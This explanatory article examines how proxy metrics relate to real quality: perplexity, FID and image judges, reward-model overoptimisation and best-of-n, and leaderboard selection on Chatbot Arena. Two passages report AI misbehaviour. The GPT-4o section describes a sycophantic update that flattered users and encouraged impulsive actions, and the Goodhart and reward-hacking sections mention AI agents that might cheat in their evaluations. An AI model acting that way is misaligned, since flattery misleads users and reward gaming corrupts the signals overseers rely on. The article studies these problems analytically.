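Suppose one model gives the answer options a total probability of 0.1, with 0.06 on the correct one. It needs 4.1 bits to encode the correct option, and it answers the question correctly. A second model gives the options a total of 0.9, with 0.3 on the correct one and 0.6 on a wrong one. It needs only 1.7 bits but answers incorrectly. Its bit count is lower only because it puts more probability on the options as a group, and this effect accounted for most of the difference between tokenisers. Both findings could be true, because a trend that is clear across a wide range of losses may be useless for ranking models whose losses are close together.

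The training objective also affects how well perplexity tracks performance. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) observes that models trained to predict several symbols at once often write better code but have worse bits per byte, probably because they no longer train only on predicting the next symbol.

### Equal loss before fine-tuning, different results after it

Most people never use a base model. Developers first fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as helpful answers. Base models with the same perplexity can respond very differently to fine-tuning.

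Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, demonstrated this with artificial sentences from a known grammar, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. Their models learned to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. They trained one model normally and another with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to identify parts of the grammar, and did the same with a lookup table of the true probabilities for comparison.

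| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss and the worst accuracy. Two models with identical probabilities would write identical text, but their internal representations can differ, and further training builds on those representations. No developer would use the spoiling objective.

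Ordinary training can cause a similar problem. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of training. After fine-tuning for instruction following, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3 per cent worse on an instruction benchmark than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2 per cent worse on science questions. The drop did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter version trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it isn't clear how much this affects larger models.

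The reason seems to be that longer training makes the weights more fragile. When Springer and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, perplexity rose more in those that had trained for longer. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage from fine-tuning as

increase in pre-training loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × (curvature of the loss in that direction)

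Perplexity measures how low the loss is at the model's current weights, but not how steeply it rises around them. Watts and colleagues compared the usual optimiser with one that favours flatter regions. At each step, this optimiser moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, measures the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. In 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code to the same level, the pre-training loss rose by 0.5 with the usual optimiser (a 65 per cent increase in perplexity) and by 0.1 with the other (11 per cent). The advantage remained when the base models started with the same loss.

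Given these results, equal perplexity does not guarantee equal capability after fine-tuning, even for models trained on the same data. Some of the damage also comes from how the models are fine-tuned. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters and found that smaller update steps preserved more of the models' general abilities at the same fine-tuning loss. They attribute the base models' fragility to the falling learning rate late in pre-training.

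### Reading text and writing it

A perplexity test measures how well a model predicts text that people have written. After each prediction, the model receives the actual next token from the text, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of writing a nonsense token at each step. Its perplexity is only about 0.1 per cent higher than it would be without this defect, but 63 per cent of its 1,000-token answers will contain at least one nonsense token.

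Choosing the most probable text doesn't guarantee good writing. If a model is stuck in a loop and gives each repeated token a probability of 0.9, 100 such tokens have a probability of about 1 in 38,000. A particular 100-token passage by a human writer, at a perplexity of 10, has a probability of 1 in 10^100. A search for the most probable continuation can therefore easily end in repetition, even if loops are rare in ordinary samples, just as the most probable sequence of flips of a coin biased towards heads is all heads.

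According to Veličković and colleagues, Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that nucleus sampling produces better text than beam search, even though the text has a lower likelihood. Beam search keeps the most probable partial texts at each step. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95 per cent.

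Some researchers also grade generated text by measuring its perplexity under a second model. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) examined a few continuations graded this way. A text made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unexpected place had the highest. Text from instruction-tuned models tended to have a higher perplexity because it was shorter and its vocabulary and sentences were more complex.

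Training on human preferences can make a model more useful but worsen its perplexity. Imagine a forum where 30 per cent of the replies to a question are helpful, 50 per cent are jokes and 20 per cent are insults. A model that matches these shares has the lowest possible perplexity over the three kinds of reply, 2.8. If preference training raises the share of helpful replies to 98 per cent and lowers the others to 1 per cent each, the perplexity on the forum's real replies rises to 25. Most people who want an answer would prefer the preference-trained model. Huang and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their main comparison because these models are no longer meant to predict arbitrary text.

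### Where perplexity is informative and where it is silent

Perplexity is most informative when a developer compares base models trained on the same data and tests them on text close to the intended use. It can then predict average performance on short tasks fairly well. It is much less informative about a particular skill, even among versions of the same model. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) tested financial language models after compression, which saves memory by storing weights less precisely or removing some of them. Perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked the compression methods correctly for classification tasks, but not for questions that involve numbers. With one method, the model kept much of its ability to classify but lost most of its ability to answer numerical questions, a difference that a single perplexity figure can't show.

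Perplexity gives almost no information about harmful behaviour. Suppose one token in a million in the test text determines whether a model refuses a dangerous request, and the model's probability of refusing falls from 0.99 to 0.01. Perplexity rises by about 0.0005 per cent, too little to notice, and most test texts contain no such requests. Testing on harmful text doesn't solve the problem, because a low perplexity on extremist posts means that the model predicts such posts well, which is useful both for filtering them out and for writing them.

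## Do automatic image scores agree with human judgement?

A model's likelihood is a poor guide to how its images look, so developers usually score the images directly, most often with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Several studies have compared FID with human judgements of the images.

### From the Inception Score to FID

FID and its predecessor, the Inception Score, both use Inception-v3, a neural network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The Inception Score is high if the network classifies each generated image confidently and the images cover many categories:

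IS = exp[average over generated images of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))]

Here p(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to each category for image x, and p(y) is that probability averaged over all generated images. If the network is certain about every image and all 1,000 categories are equally common, the score reaches its maximum of 1,000. A model that could draw only one picture per category would get the same score.

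Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that the Inception Score ignores the real data. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured a score of 232 for 50,000 real ImageNet photographs and more than 300 for several generators. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean more realistic images.

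FID does compare generated images with real ones. It takes three steps:

1. Run about 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, and record 2,048 numbers (features) for each image from the layer just before the classification.
2. Calculate the mean and covariance of the features for each set.
3. Calculate the distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances.

The formula is

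FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr[Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½]

where μ_r and Σ_r are the mean and covariance for the real images, μ_g and Σ_g are those for the generated images, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With only one feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

The one-feature version can give a distance of zero even when the real and generated distributions differ. Suppose the feature follows a standard Gaussian in real images, but in generated images it is always +1 or −1, with equal chance. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the distance is zero, although the model never produces the values near 0 that are most common in real images. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that, in general, FID can only detect differences in means and covariances.

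In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) compared a single two-dimensional Gaussian with four separate ones arranged around its centre. The Fréchet distance stays at zero as the four move outwards, provided they narrow enough to keep the overall covariance the same.

### Sample size, feature network and image processing

Even a perfect model has a measured FID above zero, because the mean and covariance of a finite sample differ slightly from the true values. The size of this error depends on the model, so it can reverse a ranking. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in real images and in a perfect model, and 0.95 in a model with too little variety. The true distances are 0 and 0.0025. With 1,000 generated images, the expected scores are 0.0015 and 0.0039, which rank the models correctly. With only 10 images, they are 0.155 and 0.145, and the worse model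 gets the lower, better score because its sample mean is less noisy.

FID uses 2,048 features and needs many images. In an ImageNet experiment, *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found that FID clearly distinguished synthetic images from real ones only with more than 2,000 samples.

The choice of network matters because a classifier can discard any information that doesn't help it tell its categories apart. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of an image affect FID most. In FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, these parts were usually outside the face, such as a seat belt or bow tie. ImageNet has categories for seat belts and bow ties but none for people.

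They then used this weakness to lower FID without improving the images. They generated many faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN, and kept a selection in which Inception-v3's top categories were as common as in the real photographs. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, or 11 per cent. But when they computed the same distance with features from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, it fell by only 0.7 per cent, so the selection was hardly better. Choosing images to match more of the categories lowered FID much further. (*AdvFD* (2026) lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 by adding visible noise to images.)

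The same thing can happen by accident. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe a FastGAN model whose FID was about as good as StyleGAN2's, although people rated its images worse. Its discriminator used a network pretrained on ImageNet, and some knowledge of ImageNet's categories leaked into the generator.

Details of image processing, such as how a program resizes images before passing them to Inception-v3, can also change FID considerably. Published FIDs are therefore comparable only if researchers computed them the same way. To compare about 20 generators, Yang and colleagues generated new images from the published models and scored them all with the same code.

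### Precision and recall

FID also combines two kinds of error in one number. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in real images, 0.5 in one model's images and 1.5 in another's, with the same mean in all three. Both models are then at a distance of 0.25 from the real images, but the first produces too little variety, while the second produces too many extreme values, which may look wrong.

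Precision and recall measure these errors separately. To calculate precision, a researcher draws a sphere around each real image in feature space, with a radius that reaches, say, its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated images.

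In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the image generator FlowAR-H and a set of held-out real photographs both had an FID of 1.68. The generator had higher precision than the photographs (0.80 versus 0.75) but lower recall (0.62 versus 0.66), so its images were less varied, which FID alone could not show.

The example also shows a problem with precision. The generated images had higher precision than the real photographs, even though they can't be more realistic. The photographs probably scored lower because some are unusual and have no close neighbours. A model can raise its precision by avoiding unusual images, even if its typical images get no better.

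### Comparisons with human judges

Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *HYPE*, showed crowd workers 50 real and 50 generated images and asked them which were real. A model's HYPE score is the percentage they got wrong, so a score of 50 means people did no better than guessing. Thirty people judged each model. On images of faces, the rank correlation between HYPE and FID was −0.029. Perfect agreement would be −1, because better models should have higher HYPE scores and lower FIDs.

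This result is based on only six cases: four GANs trained on one set of faces, and StyleGAN with two sampling methods on another. It depends largely on StyleGAN's result on the first set, where its images fooled people 50.7 per cent of the time, the highest rate of the six, but had the worst FID, 131.7. Without this case, the correlation is −0.8. For four GANs trained on CIFAR-10, the figures in the paper's table also give −0.8, although the correlation given in its text is 0.6, apparently because the values for FID and precision were swapped. The study is therefore weak evidence that FID and human judgement are unrelated.

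Its comparison of sampling with and without truncation is more informative. Truncation keeps a GAN's random input codes close to their average, which makes its images more typical and less varied. StyleGAN's faces fooled people 27.6 per cent of the time with truncation and 19.0 per cent without it, but truncation worsened its FID from 4.4 to 13.8. People who judge faces one at a time can't see that the model has stopped producing certain kinds of face. FID can detect this, so the two measures may disagree even when both are working properly.

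*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger study. It covers 41 models, including GANs, diffusion models and VAEs, trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ or a collection of bedroom photographs. The researchers generated 100,000 images with each model. More than 1,000 paid participants looked at images one at a time and judged whether each was real or generated, giving 207,000 answers in total. The researchers then compared the participants' error rates with 17 automatic metrics.

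On every dataset except CIFAR-10, none of the common metrics computed from Inception-v3's features correlated strongly with how often people failed to tell generated images from real ones. People found diffusion models' images the most realistic on three of the datasets and about as realistic as GANs' images on the face dataset, but FID often ranked GANs higher.

Diffusion models might have had worse FIDs because their images lacked variety, as in the truncation example. Stein and colleagues checked this on ImageNet by measuring how varied each model's images were within each category. GigaGAN's images were further from the real data in variety than those of most diffusion models, yet GigaGAN had a better FID. They also found no sign that people were mistaking unusual real photographs for fakes. Most of the disagreement with human judges disappeared when they computed the same Fréchet distance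 with features from DINOv2 instead of Inception-v3. This is good evidence that the main problem was Inception-v3 and not the distance formula.

Precision agreed less well with human judgement than the Fréchet distance did. Even when precision was computed with networks whose Fréchet distances agreed well with human judgement, images from models with high precision did not consistently fool more people. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend the Fréchet distance over precision, even for measuring realism.

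FID has become even less useful for comparing the best ImageNet generators since the models in that study came out several years ago. Several recent generators have an FID below 1.5, better than the 1.68 of held-out real photographs, yet Yang and colleagues found that people still preferred the photographs to images from the strongest generator they tested. They propose computing the Fréchet distance with six networks, dividing each distance by the one for real photographs, and averaging the results. Real photographs then score 1.00, and the best of the earlier generators in their comparison scores 3.04. They don't consider this average a substitute for human evaluation.

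### Copied training images

The lookup table from the discussion of likelihood stores training images and returns them almost unchanged. Its FID would be close to zero because researchers usually compute FID against the training set. People would also find its images realistic. Neither FID nor human ratings of realism would show that the model can't produce anything new.

Stein and colleagues therefore searched for generated images that nearly matched a training image pixel by pixel. Most of the models trained on CIFAR-10 had copied some images exactly. CIFAR-10 contains many duplicates, which makes copying more likely. On the larger datasets, they found no conclusive evidence of exact copying, but they did find looser copies of some ImageNet and bedroom photographs. Such copies made up less than 0.5 per cent of the images from one large diffusion model. The search could not rule out that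 models combine pieces of several training images.

Stein and colleagues also tested three automatic scores for detecting memorisation, and none was reliable. For two of the scores, they replaced the training images with test images that the models had not been trained on and so could not have copied. The results hardly changed, so these scores mainly measured something other than copying. They recommend the direct search, although it takes more work.

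### Other distances and reference images

Another way to improve on FID is to change the distance formula. Jayasumana and colleagues propose CMMD, which combines CLIP features with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD uses a function k that measures how similar two images' features are:

MMD² = (average k within the real set) + (average k within the generated set) − 2 × (average k between the sets)

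With k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the MMD for the example in which the model produces only +1 and −1 is 0.568 + 0.577 − 1.101 = 0.044, so MMD detects the difference that FID misses. This result depends on the choice of k. The kernel Inception distance (KID), an older alternative, usually uses a cubic function, which compares only the first three moments. These also match in the example, so KID would be zero.

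Jayasumana and colleagues report that FID contradicts human raters and misses gradual improvements, and that CMMD, which uses CLIP features, is more reliable and needs fewer images. But *M3-Score* (2026), a study of generated medical scans, points out that CLIP was trained mostly on natural images, so its features may be a poor basis for judging X-rays.

Even with better features, the result depends on which real images researchers use as a reference. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using between 15 and 50 denoising steps. More steps generally raised the images' scores on ImageReward, a network trained on human ratings. FID also improved when the reference images were faces, but it got worse when they came from COCO (everyday scenes), Flickr30K or ImageNet. FID mostly followed precision on the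 face datasets and recall on the other three, which are more varied. Replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2, or FID with KID, did not remove the dependence on the reference images.

In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) traced two-thirds of the increase in FID on COCO to a single direction in feature space, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. As the number of steps increased, Stable Diffusion's images became simpler on average and less like COCO's. The rise in FID correctly reflected this growing difference, but the images probably did not look worse. However, both studies used ImageReward instead of human judges and tested only one image generator.

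For video, researchers often use the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which applies the same formula to features from a network that recognises human actions. Lee and Kim describe an experiment in which Ge and colleagues distorted real videos in two equally severe ways. One distortion was the same in every frame of a video, while the other changed from frame to frame and made the video flicker. The flicker barely increased FVD, although viewers would notice it immediately. Using features from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained without labels, made the distance more sensitive to flicker.

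### Where FID is still useful

FID has practical advantages over human judges. Anyone with the same images and code gets the same number, and it takes little time to compute. A HYPE test costs about $60 per model, and repeating it with other people gives a slightly different score. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, who criticise FID, also note that earlier studies found it agreed reasonably well with human judgements of realism.

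FID reliably detects gross failures. JiT-L, a diffusion model in Yang and colleagues' study, has an FID of 2.59 with its normal 50 sampling steps. With a single step, it has an FID of 292 and produces no recognisable images.

FID can also be useful within a family of models that differ mainly in size. Yang and colleagues tested three such families:

| Model family | FID, smallest to largest | Six-network average, smallest to largest |
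|---|---|---|
| pMF | 3.31, 2.72, 2.29 | 13.70, 9.09, 6.87 |
| iMF | 3.45, 1.93, 1.82 | 15.29, 9.06, 8.39 |
| JiT | 3.71, 2.59, 1.97 | 15.65, 10.73, 7.66 |

Within each family, both scores improve with size. Among the three largest models, however, iMF has the best FID but the worst six-network average. (The two scores are not independent, because Inception-v3 is one of the six networks.)

FID can be a poor guide to realism even when comparing versions of the same model. Truncation and extra denoising steps change only how researchers sample from a model, and in the experiments above both worsened FID while improving other measures of image quality. FID is easier to interpret when a change is likely to affect realism and variety in the same way, as using a larger network often does.

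### Text-to-image models and model judges

An image generated from a prompt also has to match the prompt, and FID doesn't measure this. If a program responded to COCO's captions with COCO's own photographs in random order, its FID would be zero, but almost none of the photographs would match their captions.

CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt by comparing CLIP's features for the two. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) reports that the average ImageReward score agrees with human rankings of models better than FID or CLIPScore do.

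GenEval, a popular benchmark, uses an object detector to check whether images match simple prompts such as "five cars on the street". The detector's mistakes can matter more as image generators change. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 images that GenEval had marked as wrong, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them. This suggests that GenEval rejects many correct images, but the second judge was also a model, and the check didn't include images that GenEval had accepted.

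Newer benchmarks often use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to answer questions about each picture. *FineGRAIN* (2025) compared two such methods with people's yes-or-no judgements of whether images followed their prompts. VQAScore, an existing method, agreed with people 57.7 per cent of the time, and the paper's own method 67.4 per cent. The vision-language models often missed distorted human anatomy, and they were more likely to accept an image when their input included the original prompt.

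A judge that is often wrong about single images can still rank models correctly. Suppose a judge is right 67 per cent of the time, both for images that follow their prompts and for images that don't. If one model follows 70 per cent of prompts and another 50 per cent, the judge will on average accept 57 per cent of the better model's images and 50 per cent of the other's. With 1,000 images from each, it will almost always rank the models correctly. But if the judge overlooks a particular fault, such as extra fingers, more images won't help, and a model that often produces that fault will score too high. For this reason, *WeGenBench* (2026) tests a judge's agreement with people on pairs of images and on the ranking of models.

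Some newer automatic judges agree closely with people, but the tests are often small. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) studied whether image generators take figures of speech too literally. Scores from its judge had a rank correlation of 0.94 with average human ratings, but on only 30 images. *GRADE* (2026) checked its judge of edited images against five experts on 68 samples and found an average error of about 10 per cent of the scale. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) trained its judge on more than 130,000 images with expert ratings and reports strong agreement with experts' rankings of models, but the developers ran this test themselves.

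Changing the judge can also change the rankings. When *MDMR-Bench* (2026) replaced Gemini-3-Pro with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the top three image generators stayed the same, but three others changed places. A benchmark like this can therefore help identify the leading group without settling the order of models with similar scores.

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports results from two judges that answer the same questions about each image. If they disagree about which model is better, the result probably depends on the choice of judge. Agreement is weaker evidence that one model really is better, because both judges may miss the same faults.

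## What happens when the proxy score itself is optimised?

People use scores to improve models as well as to compare them. A developer can train a language model to get higher scores, or generate many outputs and keep the one that scores highest. Either can make the score a worse guide than before, as happened with the plausibility score for two-pixel pictures.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) traces Goodhart's law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. This can happen for several reasons, which need different remedies.

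### Noise, extremes and causes

The highest score among several models is partly luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good language models, each of which answers 70 per cent of all possible questions correctly, and tests them on 400 questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 74 per cent on average. On new questions, that model will average 70 per cent.

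Optimisation can also push a model outside the range in which people observed the correlation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the data, a reward model trained on that data may score a 3,000-word answer above a 300-word one, even though nobody wants to read an answer that long.

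Finally, a score may correlate with quality without causing it. Suppose informative answers tend to be longer because they contain more facts. Padding an answer with repetition makes it longer but no better, because it adds no facts, even if the answer is still of ordinary length. Similarly, choosing generated faces to match ImageNet's categories lowered FID without improving the images.

These mechanisms come from a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), the classification has a fourth category for adversaries who deliberately game the score, and these could include AI agents that cheat in their evaluations.

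### Reward models and best-of-n

A reward model is a neural network that gives an answer a score meant to predict how much people will like it. To train one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

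Developers then use the reward model to improve a language model. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-n selection doesn't change the weights. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Researchers measure how far either method has moved from the starting model by the KL divergence. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

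KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the better of two answers gives a divergence of 0.19 nats, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

### The true reward rises and then falls

Measuring how optimisation affects quality would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

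The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

true reward = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The table shows the curve for illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
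| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these values, the best choice is n = 147. At d = 4, the selected answers are no better than a single random answer, even though they have the highest proxy scores in the table.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. That makes it much more convincing than a curve fitted to all the results afterwards. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less. For reinforcement learning, the slightly different formula d(α − β ln d) fitted better, and the same change in quality required a much larger KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing how much optimisation different methods apply.

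Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed around zero. The average true reward of answers with a given proxy score is then

proxy score × Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(error)]

If the two variances are equal, answers with a proxy score of 3 have an average true reward of 1.5. A higher proxy score still means a better answer on average, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

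Rare but very large errors can have the same effect. Suppose a reward model is perfectly accurate except that one answer in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds 10 points to its score. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average quality of about 2.3. With 3,000 answers, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one triggers the fault, and the average quality of the selected answer drops to about 0.9. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows more generally that if large errors are common enough compared with large differences in quality, the highest proxy scores are associated with lower quality.

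The gold model in the experiment by Gao and colleagues is itself a proxy for what people want, so the results don't measure any harm from flaws in the gold model or in the human judgements behind it.

### What later studies found

That experiment used language models from the GPT-3 series, which are long out of date, but later studies found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline, so training also exploited other features. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still finds the rise and fall with best-of-n.

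*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) presents a theorem that, as n grows, the true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. As stated, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, which seems too general. In the example of the faulty reward model, average quality falls to 0.9 at n = 3,000 but climbs to about 3.2 at n = 1 million, because by then about 1,000 answers trigger the fault and the best of those gets the highest score. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

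Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but couldn't find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among possible answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew the exact quality of all these answers could do no better than choose the best one.

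If K is much larger than ln(pM), the extra divergence brings no further gain and may do harm. For best-of-n, n should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Collecting more data has rapidly diminishing returns, since going from 10,000 relevant comparisons to 100 million raises the limit on the gain by only about 40 per cent.

The derivation assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise, for instance by learning that people dislike rude answers, so the limit may not apply to them. But when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a formula of the same form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the gain.

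### Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

Benchmarks for reward models usually measure accuracy, the share of cases in which the model prefers the better answer. Accuracy seems to be a good guide to how well a reward model works for best-of-n. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of which required picking the one correct answer out of four. It then used each model to choose the best of 16 answers on other benchmarks, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.87. The reward models varied widely in quality, though, so the correlation may be weaker among the best ones.

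Accuracy is a much poorer guide for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse language models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some top-scoring reward models gave poor results because they had been built from a different starting model than the language model they were training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the language model after training.

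Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this by noting that a reward model's accuracy depends only on the order in which it ranks answers, while reinforcement learning depends on how far apart their scores are. Suppose a reward model scores a language model's typical answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and scores nonsense that the language model never writes −1. It may rank every answer correctly, but training will barely change the language model because its own answers all get nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues call the spread of these scores the reward variance, and prove that low variance makes training slow however accurate the reward model is.

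To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model using several reward models and measured how much the true reward, again from a gold model, rose after one pass through the training prompts.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the increase in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from other models | −0.51 |
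| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The experiment shows that accuracy alone is not enough, and that accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading. The negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful. One of the reward models was artificial, with perfect accuracy but scores deliberately squeezed together. Among the five ordinary ones, reward variance and accuracy on the language model's own answers correlate at 0.999, so the experiment can't separate their effects without the artificial model.

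Razin and colleagues also found that training on a proxy could at first raise the true reward faster than training on the gold model, because the proxy's scores were more spread out. As training continued, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxy and could fall. The best choice of reward model may therefore depend on the length of the training run.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

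In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It describes its explanation as an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment in which it removed one change at a time,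 so it isn't clear how much the ratings contributed.

Before release, the new model's scores on OpenAI's own test sets were generally fine, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results.

The trial with users was a weak check on the training because both relied on similar evidence. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and how much people use the model. If training teaches a model to please people in ways that don't help them, the users in a trial will probably be pleased too. A larger trial would have made the result more precise but would not have revealed the problem.

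### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that rates models by users' votes. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on 2 million such comparisons and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the rating of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

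This allows a company to benefit from noise in the ratings. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly replied that the difference is ordinary statistical noise because the margins of error overlap, but a company can still gain from that noise if it can choose the higher rating.

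The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulation. In one place they report a benefit of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ, and puts the benefit at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The identical copies allow a rough check. If their margins of about 21 points are 95 per cent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the top scorer among 27 identical models would be overrated by about 21 points on average. More votes would reduce the overrating.

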